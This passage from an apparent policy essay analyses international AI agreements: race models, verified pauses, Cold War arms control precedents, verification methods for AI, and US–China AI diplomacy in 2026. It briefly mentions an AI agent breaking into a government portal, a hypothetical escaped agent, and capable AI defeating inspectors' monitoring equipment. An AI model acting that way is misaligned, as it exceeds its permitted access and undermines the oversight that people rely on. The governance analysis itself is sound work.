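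When the prize was only 100 steps away, careless developers took over unless their risk of disaster was above about 78 per cent. When that risk was between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spread even though everyone would have been better off if all had been careful. When the prize was a million steps away, careful developers and those who copied their opponents did much better, as long as the risk of disaster or of being found out was high enough. The model does not include developers' values, so this difference came from the distance to the prize. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as some forecasters believe, states are in a situation closer to the short race.

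### How long a verified pause could last

Inspections could restore some of the fear of punishment by revealing a secret project before it wins. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examined an agreement in which two countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed capability work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has fewer of them left to learn from as it gets closer.

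But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The gap between their AI systems would look the same as before, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if inspectors catch it in time for the other country to resume work. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. As catching up gets faster, inspectors must look more often to keep the chance that high, and after 18.9 months inspections cost more than the 1.5 units each country gains from the agreement. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. If both countries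 also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked this too, the agreement could last until month 25.5.

Gan values what a country keeps after a rival's safe victory at 1 unit and control over the future at 4. In the Armstrong model's terms, that is an enmity of 0.8. Gan does not report results for other levels of enmity, but they can be calculated from the same formulas. If victory is still worth 5 units in total and the loser keeps 1.5, enmity is 0.7 and the agreement can last until about month 30. If the loser keeps only 0.5, enmity is 0.9 and the agreement fails at about month 9. On these numbers, a credible guarantee of autonomy could add many months to a pause by letting the loser keep more.

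Lower enmity does not always help, though. At an enmity of 0.6, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Below about 0.49, the threat is unnecessary because neither country would gain by cheating. Gan found a similar problem with very high risks. In one version of the example, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, for the first six months nobody would believe the leader's threat to restart.

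Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that a truce makes more sense the more evenly matched two powers are. Gan's results suggest that parity makes an agreement harder to start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin unless inspections were much cheaper. The two arguments concern different fears. Near equals have less reason to worry that one side will suddenly dominate if both keep their promises, but they have less time to react if one breaks them.

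Even with good inspections, both countries may race because each expects the other to. Gan's dates are not forecasts, since nobody has measured how much governments value control over the future. They depend on the assumption that being overtaken, even briefly, is a decisive loss. In the same example, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower would gain from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead to do something the leader could not undo.

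## Whether treaties between opposed systems have lasted

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other's system as illegitimate, and each feared that the other would gain a lead in weapons by cheating. They still agreed to limit nuclear tests and missiles, and some of those limits outlived the Soviet Union. They also agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban for most of two decades. Comparing these cases helps separate the effect of conflicting values from the effects of interests, verification and changes of government.

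### Limits on nuclear tests

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy settled for this partial ban because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resisted on-site inspections. Both superpowers kept testing intensively underground, as a participant in later negotiations recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

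In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty required little of either side. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that American officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before the defence secretary insisted on 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, and the US used the interval to test the larger warheads it wanted for its next generation of weapons.

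The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made a similar charge.

The accusation rested largely on too small a correction for differences in rock. Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens those waves, so an explosion there looks smaller than an identical one in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union did most of its testing. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s, when a formula based on Nevada tests put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. But the official estimates of Soviet tests included only about half the correction that the data suggested. With the best estimate of the correction,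 only a few Soviet tests still seemed too large, and those were within the expected random error.

Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a complete test ban, so he had a stake in this conclusion. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached the same conclusion in 1988, in a report that the Federation of American Scientists quotes.

The dispute also shows how imperfect measurements can deter cheating. Officials considered the seismic estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Critics thought this range left room to cheat, but a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of producing a reading of 150 or less. If the errors were independent, a state that ran two such tests had a 1 in 1,600 chance of escaping notice both times.

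### The Joint Verification Experiment

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on its soil. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes how an American military transport plane landed near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, where a local resident who saw it reportedly asked whether it meant war, and how the Soviet flag went up over the Nevada test site.

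The Reagan administration wanted to prove a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. In Nevada, CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic instruments, a type Washington considered inadequate, put it at 140. An American ambassador insisted that the test had been clearly below the limit. After the second explosion, in September, the White House still declared that CORRTEX had proved effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

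The experiment helped the two governments agree on detailed rules for checking tests, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was the first time they had agreed to share data from their nuclear testing programmes. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for research on AI verification.

Shared values cannot explain why the limit held, since the Soviet Union was a one-party communist state when it began to observe it. Both sides gave up little by observing it, and each could detect a large breach from outside. A change of leadership mattered more for inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted foreign inspectors on a scale that Khrushchev had refused, while also loosening censorship at home. This gives some support to the view that deep cooperation needs values to move closer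 together. But in 1979 Brezhnev's government had also been willing to accept an American seismic station near Moscow, which the United States had proposed and then dropped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Governments can also use verification as an excuse to avoid limits they don't want. Van der Vink and Paine argued that the main obstacle to stricter limits on nuclear testing was that several American administrations wanted to keep testing. A former Pentagon official said that some colleagues welcomed the arguments about CORRTEX because they delayed a complete ban.

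### How the missile treaties ended

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972, relying mostly on satellites to check each other's compliance. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and this time they let inspectors watch.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union lasted 30 years. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 so that the US could build defences against countries such as North Korea, and said that the Cold War hostility behind it no longer existed. The US left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

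New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges during the war in Ukraine, but Vladimir Putin offered to keep the main limits while the two countries negotiated. Donald Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

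*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not begin negotiations on limits.

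Changes in power and technology explain these endings better than a clash of values does. The treaty on missile defences survived almost 20 years of rivalry with a communist state and ended when relations were fairly good. The US had become much stronger than Russia by 2002, and by 2019 China's growing forces made a two-country limit look less useful to Washington. Rawls expected roughly this of a truce. But a 30-year truce would be long by the standards of AI, and it could give researchers time to work on alignment.

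Political divisions inside the US have helped weaken arms control. *Brakeman or booster?*, which examines 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, attributes the decline of arms control since the Cold War partly to the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty. According to *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018), presidents known as doves have less credibility when they argue for cuts, and need well-informed legislators to vouch for them.

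### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military use for a country with a nuclear arsenal. Three years later the US, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

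The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

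The same Soviet leaders kept to the limit on nuclear tests during these years, so their values alone cannot explain why they broke the ban on biological weapons. Seismometers could detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a biological weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine plant. The Soviet military also had more to gain from secret biological weapons than from slightly larger nuclear tests. Because the cases differ in both respects, they cannot show whether verification or military interest mattered more.

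Without inspections, the US could not prove its own honesty either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, wrote that he had believed the US was running a secret programme as well. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

People who distrust autocracies can fairly point to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union was able to hide a huge weapons programme for years, partly because it had no free press or independent legislature to expose it. But the US has also resisted stronger checks. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and put government and commercial secrets at risk.

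### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) counts the ratifications of 350 treaties and finds none with more. Communist states, monarchies, theocracies and democracies all joined, and together they have phased out almost 99 per cent of the substances the protocol covers.

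The Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile for almost every country. Thinner ozone meant more skin cancer, chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991.

Scientists can also check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. American presidents of both parties have kept the US in the agreement.

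The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that states with very different values can remove a shared danger. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no government expected CFCs to help it dominate its rivals. Companies could also replace CFCs with safer chemicals, but nobody has yet found a safe substitute for the most capable AI.

### What studies of many treaties have found

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022 and found that countries were more likely to leave when their preferred policies differed from those of other members. Countries losing power were also more likely to leave, because their bargaining position would soon be worse. Fearon gives a similar reason for why a declining state goes to war.

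The first finding suggests that disagreement weakens cooperation. But a government's preferred policies reflect its interests as well as its values, and nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. Withdrawal is often a bargaining move. By some calculations, countries carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. The US, for example, left UNESCO under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003. But a state that left an AI agreement for even two years might no longer need to return.

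Vignoli and Onderco tested how leaders' ideology affected the speed of treaty ratification in 163 countries. States with left-wing leaders were 5.9 per cent more likely to ratify a treaty in a given year than other states, which would raise a 9 per cent chance, about the average in their data, to roughly 9.5 per cent. Democracies were about 18 per cent more likely to ratify than other states, which would raise the same chance to 10.6 per cent. The difference between left and right appeared in democracies but not elsewhere, and during the Cold War but not after it. These effects are small, and they concern a leader's domestic politics rather than the ideological distance between two states.

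According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, the political scientist Tobias Risse has found that democracies support limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but favour nuclear agreements more when other democracies propose them. If the same is true of AI, democracies might reject a sensible Chinese proposal partly because it came from China. In *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, Risse (2025) also argues that smaller states whose rival is a major power support arms control less, because major powers can shape the rules to suit themselves. This conflict of interests could arise even between states with the same values.

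Lippert compared 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe since the First World War. Agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail if they limited national forces or delegated no tasks to a separate body. With so few cases, this evidence is only suggestive, but it supports giving an AI agreement its own inspectorate.

All but the last of these studies are about joining, supporting or leaving agreements. Compliance is harder to study because states choose which promises to make. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway. The 150-kiloton limit is an example. The evidence therefore suggests that disagreement modestly affects whether states join agreements and stay in them, but nobody has shown that differences in values, as distinct from interests,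 make states more likely to cheat.

### How governments could check an AI agreement

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement begin with advanced chips, because developers currently need many thousands of them to train a frontier model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours such a halt. They argue that even people who doubt that a halt is needed should want governments to be able to impose one.

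*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty under which governments would declare their large groups of chips and accept continuous checks on how operators use them. Inspectors could measure electricity, heat and network traffic, or rely on devices in the chips that would let an international body disable them. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

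| Method | What it checks | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Who makes, buys and holds advanced chips | Accounts of uranium and plutonium | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centre monitoring | Electricity, heat and network traffic | Seismic stations | Permitted and forbidden work can look alike |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and used as promised | Inspections of missile bases | Undeclared sites and the exposure of company secrets |
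| Model tests | What a model can do and whether its safeguards work | Joint measurement of nuclear tests | Hidden abilities and unreleased models |

Several imperfect methods together can work much better than one. For the seismic measurements, van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining *n* independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of *K*. Together they are accurate to within a factor of

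*K*^(1/√*n*).

A method accurate to within a factor of 2 could put a data centre's activity at anything from half to double its true level. Combining three such methods would narrow the factor to about 1.5. But that calculation assumes their errors are unrelated, and an operator who faked the electricity readings might fake the network readings too.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which would be hard to find. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand very capable AI. An AI that can find flaws in ordinary software might also find them in an inspector's monitoring equipment.

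At the end of 2026, most of this has not been put into practice. Governments do not know where all the advanced chips are, as the smuggling cases show. Model testing is the most developed method. Examples include Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which did not need Beijing's help because anyone can download the model. But no rival government has a right to inspect the models that American or Chinese companies keep private, which may be the most dangerous.

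### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Satellites can find a missile silo because it takes months to build and stays in place. A trained AI model is easier to hide because it is a file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive. A government could delete its copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another. An agreement can therefore limit the training of new models more reliably than the possession of existing ones.

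Even an accurate count of AI models would not show how capable they are. Unlike warheads of the same design, which do much the same damage, models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. A developer can also make a model more capable later with further training or better tools.

Training may also become harder to detect. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year, it would need about 300 after five years. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site's power demand would fall from 14 megawatts to less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket uses. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI projects are visible partly because they need so many chips, and that this could change. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of computers, or governments would have to restrict research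 on algorithms, which leaves even less to inspect.

Chip production is easier to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. If governments began to track new chips at the factory, within several years they would know where most of the world's computing power was, because older chips would have worn out or become obsolete.

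### Is nuclear history a poor guide?

Some people doubt that arms control offers many lessons for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, and those weapons had no commercial use. Private companies build AI, and hundreds of millions of people use it for work, study or medical advice. Limiting AI could also cost a country's economy a great deal, whereas limiting missiles could save its government money.

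Private ownership is the easier part of this objection to answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that governments already monitor many private facilities continuously, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also visit commercial plants in the US, China and many other countries, and the American chemical industry supported that treaty. The Montreal Protocol also restricted products that private companies sold at a profit.

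Treaties have also covered technology with both peaceful and military uses. In the 1970s the superpowers were still interested in using nuclear explosions for digging and other industrial work. In 1976 they signed a second treaty that applied the 150-kiloton limit to single peaceful explosions, so that neither could disguise a weapons test as a construction project.

AI's large benefits are a more serious problem. A chemical company can make fertiliser without making nerve gas, but the most capable AI models may be both the most useful and the most dangerous. A limit strict enough to prevent a catastrophe could therefore require countries to give up much more than the limit on nuclear tests did. This would make agreement harder even between countries with identical values.

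Cheating on an AI treaty could also bring a larger reward than cheating on a nuclear arms treaty. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither could have disarmed the other by hiding a few more. A hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have to detect violations sooner and miss fewer of them.

Time is also short. The treaty on underground tests was ratified 16 years after it was signed, far longer than many forecasters think it will take to develop superintelligence. Governments can move faster when their leaders want to. The second explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment took place three and a half months after the agreement in Moscow, and the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker later recalled that nobody would have believed the experiment possible a year earlier.

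## What rival governments have agreed on about AI since 2023

AI diplomacy has moved fast by the standards of arms control. Since November 2023 the United States and China have attended the same summits, held official talks under two American presidents and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has accepted a binding limit. What they signed, refused and later dropped is the most direct evidence so far of which AI agreements can survive a conflict of values.

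### Who signed at the summits

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 required little of the countries that accepted it. They agreed to identify the risks that worried them all, study those risks together and write their own policies. On the summit's second day, a smaller group that included the US, Britain and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before and after release.

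In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement on working out when a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that promised in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The US and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

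A year later, in New Delhi, all three governments backed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley plan for testing models | November 2023 | Joined | Took no part |
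| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Declaration on human control of AI | September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
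| Paris Call | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Conflicting values explain this pattern poorly. Americans and Chinese disagreed about liberty and authority as much in 2023, when both governments signed at Bletchley, as they did in 2025, when only China signed in Paris. The American president had changed in between. China's choices seem to have depended more on who was in charge. It signed texts about access and development, and stayed away when the US and its allies were designing the tests or the military rules.

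The only two texts in the table that both governments signed, at Bletchley and New Delhi, would not have required either of them to change anything it was doing.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The longest-lasting AI agreement between the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

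The American and Chinese leaders agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons only four months after China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. They could still agree because neither had to give anything up. Neither an American president nor a general secretary of the Communist Party wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. An American might defend the rule because voters can hold a president to account, and a Chinese official because the Party must command the army. This is the sort of agreement Sunstein described, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons.

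The agreement is also very narrow. Biden and Xi did not rule out using AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. If an AI system reported an attack with 97 per cent confidence and a president had six minutes to decide what to do, the president would control the decision only in a limited sense. Neither country could verify that the other was keeping its word, since that would mean inspecting the other's most secret computers.

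American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Lima, but the talks did not last. A National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. According to Asia Society, neither the channel nor the envoy's position survived the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the Biden administration had staffed the channel. The Americans who ran the talks left and nobody took over, so the talks ended without Beijing breaking them off over a matter of principle.

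### From Beijing to Washington

In May 2026 Donald Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

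Little became public until 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. That was probably wise, because neither side was likely to compromise on them.

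Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the US regulated its most advanced models enough. American officials more often complain about Chinese models. Each side now thinks the other is careless, which gives both a reason to want warnings.

Trump, meanwhile, was telling the public that he did not want new guardrails because they might make the US lose its lead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted this with what Trump's officials were doing in private. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

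### Comparing the two governments' texts

Each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' clauses on AI, which match almost word for word on substance. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their timing differed slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", which would have allowed an earlier meeting, while China expected it "in November 2026".

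The United States and China differed more over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's list uses only "AI". When reporters asked, China's foreign ministry said it respected Trump's choice of term (*China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, CNA, 2026), which falls short of adopting it.

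The Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI, so the name would not help an official decide whether a misbehaving chatbot was an "SI incident". Neither government has defined an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The lists also describe the wider relationship a little differently. In May the White House based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and China's September list adds "respect" at the front. Chinese diplomats often use that word to mean leaving other countries' political systems alone, so China may be hinting that it wants the kind of assurance that supporters of an autonomy guarantee recommend. In November, Bessent preferred "balance and reciprocity".

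Outside AI, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through contacts between officials below the leaders.

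### How much an incident channel could do

Governments need very few shared values to maintain a warning channel. Each side only has to want warning of an escaped AI agent and a chance to explain its own accidents before the other mistakes them for attacks. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, much as OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal. Chinese officials would have no quick way to tell whether the US government had ordered the break-in. A call from Washington might stop them from retaliating.

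But Washington can only report what it knows. If a company is as slow to disclose a breach as OpenAI was in Australia, a channel between governments will be of little use in the first hours of a crisis. Chinese secrecy could also delay a warning.

A government may also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China's leaders have tended to treat such conversations as a sign of good relations and to withhold them when relations are bad, which is when American officials consider them most useful. If that difference persists, the AI channel could fail in the crisis it was built for, even though both governments want to avoid accidents.

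### The understanding in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

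Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in a single sentence, that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, more narrowly, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

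The two versions would have very different effects. Warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. A rule about any military decision would forbid this, and neither navy is likely to accept such a rule. A rule about major military actions would allow these guns and apply to something like an air campaign or an invasion. Bessent also told CNBC that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, so the leaders probably meant the narrower version, if they had a precise meaning in mind.

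Even the narrow rule goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in another way, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in every strike but may have little control over any of them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported more than a week after the Trump-Xi agreement that neither side had explained how it would work.

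The evidence for the agreement also comes mainly from one side, through Bessent's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said Xi called for preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. By contrast, both governments included the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons in their own published accounts.

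The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has even less support. The phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no source for it. The same article also reported that the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, whereas AsiaOne, using a Reuters report published two days later, expected the truce to depend on another summit in December. The closest first-hand statement comes from Trump, who told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together (Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致*, 2026), but neither leader has published any.

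On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the Chinese and US governments discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri 2026). This would be harder than warning each other about accidents, because it would affect what companies can sell and when.

### What the two governments refused

At the same summit Trump told other leaders that the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged cooperation on safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions. Trump's opposition to global regulation is compatible with his willingness to make rules with Xi, because he objected to a larger body making rules for the US. China has more to gain from wide forums, where many developing countries share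 its complaints about American control of the technology. In July Xi had called for common rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had complained about this gap in the controls in May. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he was defending the second view while practising something closer to the first.

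The same week, the US signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing lines by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Beijing had given Amodei much the same answer in September.

China did not cancel the meeting, though. It had stopped nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024, but in 2026 it kept talking about AI safety despite a new round of chip restrictions. This gives some support to the view that a shared danger is enough for cooperation, at least on measures that require this little of either state. China may also have kept talking because Xi was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well, and because both leaders had a trade truce to protect, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027. George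 Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

At the United Nations, the US and China at first supported each other's proposals on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, also non-binding and co-sponsored by the US, on helping poorer countries build up their AI.

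US support for the UN's role in AI also ended after the change of president. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. The US objected to the UN's role, but most of its allies did not.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with thousands of participants (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists its four themes as safe and trustworthy AI, the opportunities AI offers, the gap between richer and poorer countries, and human rights. This broad agenda gave almost every government a reason to come, but it also meant that an agreement on loss of control would have to compete with disputes over money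 and rights. Brookings concluded in August that the UN forum was making progress even as the American and Chinese approaches moved further apart.

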